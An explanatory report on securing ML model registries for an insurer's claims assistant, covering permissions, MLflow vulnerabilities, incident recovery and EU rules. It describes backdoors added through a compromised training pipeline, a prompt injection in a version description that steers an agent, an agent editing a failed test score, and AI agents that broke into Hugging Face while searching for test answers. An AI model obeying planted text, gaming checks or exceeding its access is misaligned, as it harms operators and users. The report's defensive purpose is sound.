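Published advice often focuses on the first of these powers. RAND, a research institute, lists 19 security controls for model weights and gives model theft as a reason for 16 of them. It recommends restricting access by role and keeping a central inventory of production models, but none of its controls separates the power to add a model from the power to approve one. An unauthorised change would probably cost the insurer more than a stolen copy, because its base model is public.

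### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "evaluator", and assigns people and service accounts (identities used by programs) to it. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator removes one role instead of finding and removing each permission separately.

Attribute-based control also uses facts about the request. For example, a rule might let an account mark a version as ready for approval only if the version is currently in testing. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker*, SageMaker supports such rules because a policy can depend on both a version's current stage and the stage the request would give it.

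Roles alone can't stop people approving their own work. Suppose a trainer covers for an approver and holds both roles for a week. Role-based control would let her train version 8 and then release it. An attribute rule can compare the account that created the version with the account approving it, and block the approval if they match. This enforces separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both make a change and approve it.

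Attributes also keep the number of roles down. With five jobs and three assistants (home, motor and travel), the insurer would need 15 roles without attributes, but only five with a rule that matches each person's line of business to the model's. However, it becomes harder to work out what an account can do, because that depends on the request.

### Permissions for the claims assistant

The insurer could divide the powers among five identities. The trainer and the release approver are people, and the other three are service accounts.

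| Power | Trainer | Training pipeline | Evaluator | Release approver | Serving system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights | No | Base model only | Yes | No | Approved versions |
| Add a version | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit metadata | Description only | At registration only | No | No | No |
| Record test results | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approve | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Move the alias | No | No | No | Yes | No |
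| Deploy | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read logs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delete, change permissions or erase logs | No | No | No | No | No |

The trainer can try out a model through a test server but can't upload one, so every version comes from the pipeline and has a lineage record. This will annoy people who like to fix an adapter on their own laptop.

Someone who steals a trainer's password can rewrite some descriptions but can't add a version or move the alias. However, the trainer also writes the training code, which the pipeline runs with its own permissions, so anyone who can change that code without a review can do whatever the pipeline can. If a second employee has to approve each code change, one stolen password probably isn't enough to do this.

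An attacker who has compromised the training pipeline can add a backdoor during training and register the resulting model with a plausible lineage record. If the evaluator's tests don't contain the backdoor's trigger, the model can still score well and the approver may sign off on it. The attack then succeeds even though every permission worked as intended.

The insurer can make this harder by starting each training run on a fresh machine, blocking internet access and limiting who can change the pipeline. It could also retrain version 8 on a separate system and compare the two models' answers, but runs differ slightly even without tampering, and the prompts used for the comparison are unlikely to include the trigger.

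A dishonest approver can't create a bad version but can promote one that already exists. If one approval is enough, the approver could put version 5 back in production, and an accomplice could then collect twice on the same invoice. Requiring a second approver prevents this unless the two collude.

So once the insurer has code review and a second approver, the compromised pipeline is the only one of the three that still succeeds alone. Outside these cases, an attacker who controls the serving system can alter recommendations as they leave the server, without touching the registry. An administrator who can change permissions could also create two fake approvers, so permission changes need a second person's approval too.

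### What current products can separate

A registry can enforce this division only if its permissions are fine-grained enough. Most importantly, the registry must be able to let an account add a version without giving it permission to choose which version is in production.

| Product | Can the two powers be separate? | What can change in an existing version? |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow before 3.17 | No | Description and tags, with no documented lock on the files |
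| MLflow 3.17 and later | Probably, but test it | The same |
| Databricks Unity Catalog | Yes | Comment and tags |
| Amazon SageMaker | Yes, with carefully written policies | Status and stage, and possibly file locations |
| Snowflake | Yes, with a production tag or a separate schema | The owner has full control |
| Azure Machine Learning | Yes, with a custom role | Mainly description and tags |
| Hugging Face organisations | No | Nothing in a commit, but branches move |

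Access control in MLflow is off until the operator turns it on. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes the older system, in which the EDIT permission lets an account add a version and move any alias. Strangely, deleting an alias requires a higher permission. Someone who stole a trainer's password could therefore put any version into production. The login page doesn't limit attempts, and the first administrator account has a default password published in the documentation, which operators should change immediately.

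MLflow added reusable roles in June 2026 (Watanabe, 2026, *MLflow 3.13.0*). MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains that, since version 3.17, administrators can also set permissions for model versions separately from those for the model itself. The insurer could give its pipeline READ on models and EDIT on versions. That should let the pipeline change versions but not move the alias, provided MLflow treats an alias as part of the model, which the documentation doesn't specify. The insurer should test this by logging in as the pipeline and trying to move the alias.

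These version permissions can't be limited to a particular model. They apply to every model the account can read. On a default server, an account can read all models, so the home-claims pipeline could add versions to the motor-claims model unless the administrator changes the default.

Databricks' Unity Catalog, which governs data and models, has a privilege just for adding model versions. According to the *Unity Catalog privileges reference*, it doesn't let the holder run, modify or tag them. Only the model's owner or a top-level administrator can set an alias, according to *Uc Registered Models*. This separation is fairly new. In a 2025 copy of *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, an account had to own the model to add a version, so a training pipeline that added versions could also move the alias.

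The MANAGE privilege undermines the separation because its holders can grant themselves any privileges they lack or transfer ownership of the model. Owners can also delete a version and its aliases, and Databricks warns that nobody can undo a deletion. The insurer should give ownership to an administrators' group that nobody uses for daily work, and have the release process act through that group.

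In SageMaker, AWS lets customers write a policy for each action and attach conditions to it. The sample policies in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* give a data scientist, a quality assurance specialist and a lead engineer control of different stages. This is close to what the insurer needs, but the insurer shouldn't copy the policies unchanged.

The samples restrict changes to a version's stage and stage status, but not to its separate approval status. Setting the approval status to "Approved" can start a deployment automatically, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. AWS accepts stage and approval changes in the same update request, so the sample policy for data scientists appears to let them approve a model for production while updating its development stage. The insurer should restrict the approval status as well. The samples also call one stage "QA" in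 the text and "Staging" in the code, so a copied policy would block the move that the text describes.

Rejecting one model version can deploy another. In AWS's project templates, changing a version's status from "Approved" to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. Suppose nobody changed version 5's status when the insurer withdrew it. Someone with permission only to reject versions could return it to production by rejecting versions 8, 7 and 6.

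In Snowflake, if production uses the default version or an alias, the model's owner controls both building and releasing the model. A company that wants a different role to promote models can give a production role control of a tag that names the live version, or have that role copy approved versions into a production schema where the developers have no rights. The sample set-up for copying gives one role all the privileges of both developers and production staff, so a single account could build a model and release it. Copying requires only read access to the development model, so the insurer should grant only that.

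Azure's built-in data scientist role allows almost every action in a machine-learning workspace, including registering and deploying models. A company that wants to give these two permissions to different people has to create a custom role. In a Hugging Face organisation, anyone with the write role can change any of the organisation's repositories. Files pushed to the main branch immediately become the default download, so pushing a new version also releases it, except to users who have pinned a commit.

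Some registries have even coarser access controls. According to Cloudera's *Model access control*, whoever registers a model owns it and can make it either private or visible to everyone.

An insurer whose registry has only coarse permissions can move the release decision out of it. The insurer can treat the alias as a label for people to read, and keep the approved manifest digest in a configuration file that only two people acting together can change. The deployment job reads the file and ignores the alias. A thief who moved the alias would confuse some employees but wouldn't change which model runs in production. Every registry product still needs digest checks, because locking a version's record doesn't lock its files.

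### Two approvals for one release

For two-person approval, the insurer could use this procedure:

1. The deployment job proposes a change that names version 8's manifest digest.
2. Two people, neither of whom trained version 8, read the test record and approve that digest.
3. Any change to the digest cancels both approvals.
4. The job checks that two different accounts approved, then deploys.

They should approve each deployment, and not only the model. Otherwise one person could bring back version 5, whose original signatures are still valid.

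### Credentials, logs and emergencies

Each program should have its own service account, which no person can log in to. If programs and employees all share an "ml-team" account, no one can tell from the log whether the pipeline or an employee moved the alias, and an attacker who breaks into any one program gains all of the account's permissions.

The accounts should use short-lived credentials. Training takes hours, so the pipeline waits until training finishes to prove its identity to a token service. It then receives a token that works for 15 minutes and can only add versions to the claims assistant. A thief who finds the token the next day can't use it. MLflow's standard set-up uses passwords, which it can read from an unencrypted file in the user's home folder, and a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Companies can plug in a different login method. Short-lived tokens don't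 help much while an attacker still controls the pipeline, because the pipeline can keep requesting new ones.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or remove old ones. The insurer should keep it in a separate cloud account that the registry's administrators can't control. Each entry can include a digest of the previous entry, so removing one breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain after a removal, so the insurer should also copy the latest digest to another system every hour.

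The log has to record changes as well as use. *Model Gateway* describes an audit log that records each request to run a model, including the input and whether the request succeeded. For a disputed claim, that log would show which model ran. To find out why version 5 was running, the insurer would also need a record of the alias's old and new values, which account changed it and when.

An emergency ("break-glass") account can bypass the normal process when that process is too slow or has broken down, for example when both approvers are ill. Using the account should immediately alert the security team and several managers, the access should expire within an hour or so, and somebody uninvolved should review every action the next day. Without such an account, people will share passwords in a crisis and keep sharing them afterwards.

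### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. The cause was one of the best-known unauthorised changes to a chatbot, and permissions on the weights would not have prevented it.

In a statement the next day, xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt (its standing instructions) at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The new instructions directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person, whom xAI didn't name, had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

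It was the second such incident in three months. In February, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee had made that change without asking anyone.

xAI announced three measures after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second addresses the cause most directly, because a review that one person can skip is only a convention. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise them, but outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Monitoring shortens an incident without preventing it. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the model that had been live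 for 16 hours.

The insurer's assistant has the same weakness if any engineer can edit the file containing its system prompt. An edit would take effect without a new model version, a test or an approval. The system prompt should therefore be in the signed manifest with the chat template, and changes to it should go through the release gate.

### AI agents with registry credentials

AI agents now use registries too. Eli Lilly's *Model Gateway* lets them find and run models, and register new ones that combine several models' predictions. MLflow's assistant shows its tool calls and approval requests as it works.

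An agent is an unusual user because it acts on text that other people wrote. Someone with permission to edit descriptions could write in version 9's description that the tests have passed and that the production alias should move to it. An agent asked to tidy up the registry might read this as an instruction. An agent told to release version 8 could also find that the quickest way is to edit a failed score.

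An agent should not be able to approve a version, record test results, move the production alias, deploy, delete, change permissions or erase logs. It can usefully read metadata, compare versions, draft release notes and propose training runs. If it proposes a run, the pipeline adds the resulting version under the pipeline's own identity, after the usual code review.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, calls the underlying problem "excessive agency". It advises giving an agent as few tools and permissions as possible and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises checking permissions in the system that receives the request, instead of letting the model decide what is permitted. Telling an agent in its prompt not to change the alias doesn't meet that standard, since other text may override the instruction.

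Agents often run with the credentials of the employee who started them. An agent using an approver's login could approve releases, and the log would show a human decision. The insurer should give each agent its own account and record which employee started it. Approval should require a step the agent can't perform, such as touching a hardware key.

Agents that run under administrators' accounts need particular care in MLflow. A DENY permission normally overrides any other grant, but MLflow doesn't apply it to accounts that manage a whole workspace, so an agent using such an account has full control of every model there.

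Registries are starting to hold agents' instructions as well as models. MLflow 3.18 added an experimental registry for "skills", which are packages of instructions that agents install. A team can select a skill by a fixed version or an alias such as "production". An agent with permission to move that alias could change its own instructions and those of other agents on the team, so skills, like models, need separate authors and approvers.

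### The cost of asking for approval

Many engineers object that strict approval slows down urgent fixes and soon becomes a formality. In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on surveys of software teams, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed just as often as other teams'. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

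The survey shows a correlation, which may arise because organisations with fragile systems are more likely to set up committees. It also measured accidental failures, whereas the insurer's second approver is there partly to stop fraud. Still, the survey is a good argument for having changes approved by people who understand the model rather than by a monthly meeting of senior managers.

For most fixes, waiting for a second approver does little harm. Suppose version 8 makes serious errors on 1.5% of claims and version 7 on 1%. At 2,000 claims a day, that is 10 extra errors a day, so a four-hour wait adds about two. A fault that shows customers each other's details is too serious to leave in place that long. The insurer can prepare for it by having both approvers authorise version 7 as the rollback target when they release version 8. One person on call can then roll back to version 7 immediately,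 but can't choose any other version.

It is harder to stop approvers from approving releases out of habit. Suppose a careful approver notices 70% of bad releases. Two careful approvers working independently would catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and notices only 40%, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, which is less than one careful approver would catch alone.

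Asking for approval less often should help. Correcting a description or releasing to a test server doesn't need two people. When approval is necessary, the approver should see what has changed since version 7, such as the 50 answers that got worse, rather than a page of green ticks. The insurer can also measure approvers' attention by occasionally submitting a version it knows is bad, blocked from deployment, and counting how many approvers sign it.

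## How have registries' own access controls failed?

Dividing permissions between a trainer, an approver and a pipeline protects the insurer only if the registry always enforces the division. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in MLflow that let people bypass its permissions or login.

| Flaw | Missing check | What an intruder could do | First fixed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2635 | A password unique to each installation | Log in as administrator and change anything | 3.16.1 |
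| CVE-2026-2651 | Permission to write to a particular file | Overwrite other users' files | 3.10.0 or after 3.10.1 (accounts conflict) |
| CVE-2026-2734 | Permission to see a particular model | Read the details of every model version | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-69148 | Permission to read the files behind a new version | Read other users' files | 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-64849 | A login, and a full check of where the server sends requests | Steal the server's cloud credentials | 3.15.0 |

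### The default administrator password

For years, the first administrator account on every MLflow server started with the same published password. If the operator hadn't changed it, anyone who could reach the server could log in, create users, grant permissions and replace models.

Public databases differ on which MLflow release fixed the default-credentials flaw CVE-2026-2635. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists the fix as 3.8.0rc0, a test release, and Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* also treats 3.8.0 as safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists only version 3.4.0 as affected. A May copy of Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package* (2026) lists every version from 2.3.2 onwards as affected, with no released fix.

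The evidence best supports 3.16.1 as the release in which MLflow removed its default password. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports security flaws to software makers and employs the researcher who found this one, updated its advisory, *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), in October to name that release. MLflow's own notes, copied in Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), also record the removal in 3.16.1, on September 17. That was eleven months after the Zero Day Initiative reported the problem and nearly seven months after it told the public. MLflow's manual still gave the password in June, long after the release of 3.8.0.

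The disagreement matters because companies use these databases to decide what to fix. Tenable's scanner checks the version number that a server reports but doesn't try the default password, so it would pass a server running 3.9.0 with that password still in place. Upgrading may not be enough, because MLflow uses the configured password only when it creates the account, so an existing administrator probably keeps the old one. The insurer should change the password whatever version it runs, and check for administrator accounts that nobody recognises.

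### Uploads, searches and new versions

Three of the flaws required an ordinary login, so only employees and people who had stolen an employee's password could exploit them.

CVE-2026-2651 affected MLflow servers that handle file transfers themselves. When an account uploaded a large file in several parts, MLflow didn't check whether the account had permission to write to that file. A trainer with no right to upload models could have replaced version 8's adapter. If the file was a pickle, the trainer could also have run code on any machine that loaded it. A server that checked the adapter against a signed manifest would have refused to load the replacement.

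The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) gives 3.10.0 as the release that fixed the problem, but the entry's list of affected versions runs up to 3.10.1. Operators should assume that 3.10.1 is unsafe.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) describes a flaw in search that let any logged-in user list every version of every model, including models the user had no permission to see. The results included names, descriptions, tags and the addresses where the files were stored, but not the files themselves. A description such as "retrained after the duplicate invoice problem" would still be useful to a fraudster.

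CVE-2026-69148 exposed files in MLflow, where a new model version can refer to files from an earlier training run. According to Lutra Security's *MLflow* (2026), MLflow checked that the files were inside that run's folder but not that the user had permission to read them. Someone working on motor claims could have used a new version to read the home-claims adapter, along with any customer details it had memorised. Signatures don't prevent this, because they detect changes to a file and copying doesn't change it.

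### The webhook flaw

A webhook is a message that a server sends to another program when something happens. The insurer might use one to start its evaluation job whenever the pipeline registers a new version. MLflow lets users choose the address that receives the message and test that it works.

CVE-2026-64849 came from MLflow's test feature, which didn't require a login on a server with default settings. MLflow checked the address, but not thoroughly enough to stop the request from going elsewhere, and it returned the reply to whoever had asked for the test. An outsider could therefore use the server to read from internal systems they couldn't reach directly.

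Those systems included the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where programs on a virtual machine get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. Attackers used the flaw to steal these credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, which cites the security company WatchTowr.

The flaw's official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), appeared on the evening of August 17. WatchTowr reported attacks within hours. On August 19, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. It gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, which is short by government standards but much longer than the few hours before attacks were reported. A company that installs updates once a month would be exposed for about 15 days on average after a flaw like this became public.

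GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in MLflow versions before 3.9.0 that let logged-in users send webhook requests to internal systems. The developers added a protection in 3.10.0, but CVE-2026-64849 bypassed it.

### Several routes to the same file

The three permission flaws have a common cause. MLflow's developers had to attach a separate permission check to each of the many ways to reach a model, such as opening its page, searching for it, uploading a file in one piece or several, or creating a version that refers to it. GitLab traces CVE-2026-2734 to the omission of the version search from three lists of operations that needed a check. Two of the lists were for one of MLflow's query interfaces, and the third was for the other.

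MLflow's server was built on two web frameworks, and in versions up to 3.9.0 the login check covered only part of one of them. According to Rapid7, a security company, this let outsiders submit jobs and read the results even when the operator had turned the login system on.

On September 4, MLflow 3.16.0 reversed the default. A server that uses the login system now refuses any request that has no permission rule, instead of allowing it. Because of a forgotten rule, the new default almost immediately blocked the web pages for everyone except administrators, until 3.16.1 fixed it. That is annoying, but a company notices this kind of mistake much sooner than one that gives people access they shouldn't have.

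The new default doesn't help when a rule exists but checks the wrong thing, as in CVE-2026-69148. These mistakes have also been hard to remove. Version 3.17.0, released in October, included fixes for at least 13 security advisories. One fix closed another way to see model versions without permission, seven minor releases after the fix for CVE-2026-2734. Another further tightened the check on creating versions, because a request could name the source files in a form that the check didn't recognise. Version 3.18.0 fixed several more cases in which the registry could check permission for one item but carry out the request on another.

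So the insurer should run a current release, not just the first one that fixes a particular flaw. After each upgrade, it should also log in as the trainer and as the pipeline and try the actions each account is not supposed to perform. It should test both the web pages and the programming interface, because the server may still accept a request even if the page has no button for it.

### Credentials worth more than models

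A thief who copied the insurer's adapter would get only a claims assistant built for that insurer. The registry server's cloud credentials could be far more valuable, depending on what they give access to.

The server's cloud account needs at least read and write access to the model files. Someone with the account's credentials can replace version 8's adapter directly in the storage bucket, bypassing MLflow's permission checks. If an administrator gave the server broad permissions to save time, the same credentials might also give access to the claims database.

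MLflow also has a gateway that passes requests to outside AI providers and stores the API keys those requests are billed to. In version 3.9.0, any logged-in user could list the gateway's secrets, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-3198* (2026).

The insurer can reduce the damage by giving the registry server access to only two storage buckets, one of which holds approved versions that the server can read but not change. The gateway should run on a different machine, and the registry shouldn't be reachable from the internet. These measures wouldn't prevent another flaw, but they would limit what a thief could take by exploiting it.

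### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some of their usual safeguards removed, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

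Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the Hub. It made a stronger claim about its own software, reporting that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. That implies investigators checked the files themselves.

There is good reason to believe the first statement. The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, most of which failed, and the agents seem to have been searching for test answers rather than trying to control other people's models. But a search can find only what is in the surviving records, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the actions as "recovered", so there may have been others that left no trace. The finding also covers only public models, and Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder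 had reached customers' or partners' data when it published.

The insurer can check its base model without relying on the investigation, because it recorded the digests when it copied the model to its internal mirror before July. If the same commit on the Hub still has those digests, the copy there now matches the one from before the intrusion. A company that first downloaded the model in late July has no earlier record, so it would need the developer's signature or another company's digests.

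Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

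OpenAI shut down the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also imposed stricter controls on its research systems, accepting that they would slow research. The plan in OpenAI's later technical report includes tighter network access, regular automated security tests and a central team for incidents. Better coordination would have helped. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to get some stolen credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

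### Recovering from a suspected compromise

Suppose the insurer learns on August 20 that its registry, an MLflow 3.14 server open to the internet, had the webhook flaw, but doesn't know whether anyone exploited it. Installing version 3.15 stops new attacks through the flaw, but the insurer also has to cancel any stolen credentials and undo any changes attackers made.

1. **Freeze promotion.** Nobody moves an alias, deploys a version or uploads a new one. The insurer also turns off automatic retraining and clean-up jobs, which could overwrite evidence or delete version 7. It copies the logs and the server's disk before changing anything. Replicas that are already running can continue for the moment, but a replica that crashes should stay down until the files have passed step 3.

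2. **Close the hole, then rotate credentials.** Rotating means issuing new credentials and revoking the old ones. The order matters, because an intruder who still has access can steal the replacements. The insurer should replace everything the server could reach, and not only what the logs show somebody using. That covers cloud keys, database passwords, gateway API keys and the pipelines' tokens. If the intruder could have used the signing key, the insurer has to replace that too and stop trusting signatures from the exposed period.

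3. **Compare the live files with an independent manifest.** The insurer needs a copy of version 8's manifest that the registry's accounts could never change, such as one in the separate cloud account that holds its logs. A clean machine computes the digests of the files on each replica and in the registry, because a compromised server could report whatever the intruder wanted.

4. **Restore.** The insurer builds a new registry server instead of cleaning the old one, and copies in files whose digests match. The database needs just as much attention. Somebody has to compare its users, permissions, aliases and test scores with a backup from before the exposed period, since a later backup might contain an administrator account that the intruder created.

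5. **Retest.** The restored version goes through the release gate again on the production software, and the team compares its answers with the recorded ones. A difference could come from a lost setting rather than an attack, but it needs an explanation either way. Two approvers then lift the freeze.

The comparison in step 3 has four possible results:

| Files on the replicas | Files in the registry | Likely explanation |
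|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Nobody has changed the files since the insurer made the manifest |
| Match | Differ | Somebody changed the registry after the replicas loaded version 8 |
| Differ | Match | The replicas loaded another version, or somebody changed them directly |
| Differ | Differ | The replicas probably loaded files that somebody had already changed |

The second result is easy to miss because customers still get the right model. The next restart would load the altered files, or fail if the server checks digests.

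A perfect match doesn't rule out tampering before the insurer made the manifest. If the pipeline trained version 8 while the intruder had access, the manifest could record an adapter that was already poisoned. The insurer therefore has to decide when the exposed period began. August 17 is too late, because MITRE's record shows that somebody reserved the flaw's number on July 20, so at least one person had known about it for four weeks by then. The cautious choice is to count from the day the insurer first put an affected version online. It should retrain any adapter made since then from checked data, on a clean pipeline. If that leaves no version it can trust, handlers can assess claims without the assistant for a few days.

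Language models can speed up reading the logs. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, and estimates that this would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The insurer could prepare a similar model in advance, but should store it outside the registry it might have to investigate.

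### Running a registry or renting one

An organisation can run MLflow itself or use a managed version. MLflow lists Databricks, Amazon SageMaker, Azure ML and Nebius as hosts.

The strongest argument for a managed registry is that the provider installs the updates. MLflow published six releases in its main line between September 4 and November 4, 2026. Two of them, 3.17.0 and 3.18.0, required operators to back up the database, stop every server and upgrade them together. A small team will be tempted to delay such an upgrade, but attackers exploited the webhook flaw within hours. However, a managed service's customers usually can't see when the provider installed a fix or whether the flaw affected them. Providers often replace MLflow's login system with their own, so some of the 2026 flaws may never have applied to their services.

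A self-hosted registry can be much harder to reach. WatchTowr reported that the attacks in August targeted cloud-hosted servers. Outsiders couldn't have directly attacked a server on a private network, though an employee or a compromised program inside the network still could have. A self-hosted registry is also a less valuable target, since an intruder who breaks into a provider may reach many customers at once.

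After an incident, the insurer could examine its own server's disk and logs, while a customer of a managed registry mostly has to accept the provider's findings. But the disk and logs are of little use without people who know how to analyze them. Hugging Face had a security team, its own detection software and outside forensic specialists, which few insurers could match.

The number of published flaws is a poor way to compare MLflow with a provider's hosted registry. Anyone can read MLflow's code, and its developers publish the flaws people find. A provider can fix a flaw in its own service without telling anyone, so a short public list may mean good security or just less disclosure.

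A company that can't install an urgent fix within a day would probably be safer with a managed registry. Self-hosting makes sense for a company with a private network and engineers on call, particularly if its models contain data it doesn't want to give to a provider. Either way, the insurer should keep its manifests, and backups of the approved files, in an account that the registry and its administrators can't change.

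## What do laws, standards and AI laboratories require?

Few laws mention model registries, but several require records and controls that a registry can provide. Laws, official guidance, standards and company commitments differ in how binding they are. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law. Official guidance explains how an authority reads the law or judges the firms it supervises. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and a company can change its own commitments at any time.

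### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act doesn't specify when somebody who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used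 to train the original model.

For many language models, the Commission accepts this estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer trained the insurer's base model on 15 trillion tokens, and the insurer fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old claims.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
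| Base model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Version 8 | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Version 8 is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. The insurer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, far more text than all its claims contain. The true gap is even larger because LoRA skips the calculations for updating the base weights.

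If the insurer didn't know the original model's training compute and couldn't estimate it, it would use a fixed threshold: a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Version 8's compute is about 1/7,000 of the lower threshold.

The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold at present and calls it forward-looking. The threshold is simple to apply, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model's safety has changed. Cao and colleagues showed that even a short run on harmless data can sharply weaken a model's refusals. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change, a modification that uses little compute but has drastic effects may not be exempt. Still, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning won't create provider duties.

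The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and meet the extra safety and security duties. The rules can still apply to a model kept in-house, because the Commission counts internal use that is essential to a service for customers or affects people's rights. With hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear who has modified the model, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

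The developer of the base model may not have to give the insurer all the information the insurer wants. Providers of genuinely open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply documentation to companies that build on those models, but they must still publish a summary of the training content. For models on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

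### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates complete AI systems and imposes much heavier duties on those it classifies as high-risk. In insurance, that category covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies. A health insurer's pricing model would be high-risk, but an assistant for burst-pipe claims in the same registry probably would not.

**Logging.** A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, in enough detail to help identify new risks and substantial modifications. To serve that purpose, the logs need to contain the manifest digest and not only the alias. The provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

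**Cybersecurity.** The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the part of the EU AI Act most relevant to tampering. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which would include a base model with a backdoor. The Act doesn't prescribe specific methods, such as signatures or digests.

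A **substantial modification** is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change to another company's high-risk system becomes its provider, and the system needs a new assessment. The definition depends on the change's effects and sets no compute threshold, so a 17-megabyte adapter could qualify.

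None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as health insurance pricing, now have until December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

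Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow a "harmonised" standard are legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. No harmonised standard yet covers how to protect models from tampering.

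A high-risk system already in use before its deadline is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The Act's preamble equates "significant change" with substantial modification. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged. It also means a health insurer may have to prove which version it was running on December 1, 2027 and what it has changed since, which is hard without manifests and lineage records.

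### Rules for insurers, banks and medical devices

If the insurer operates in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already covers its releases. DORA has applied to most financial firms, including insurers, since January 17, 2025. Firms must keep an inventory of their information assets, and must record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems. Detailed rules under DORA also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it, which comes closer to a legal requirement for separation of duties than anything in the AI Act. DORA doesn't single out AI models, but the claims assistant is software the business depends on, so replacing version 7 with version 8 would almost certainly count as a change.

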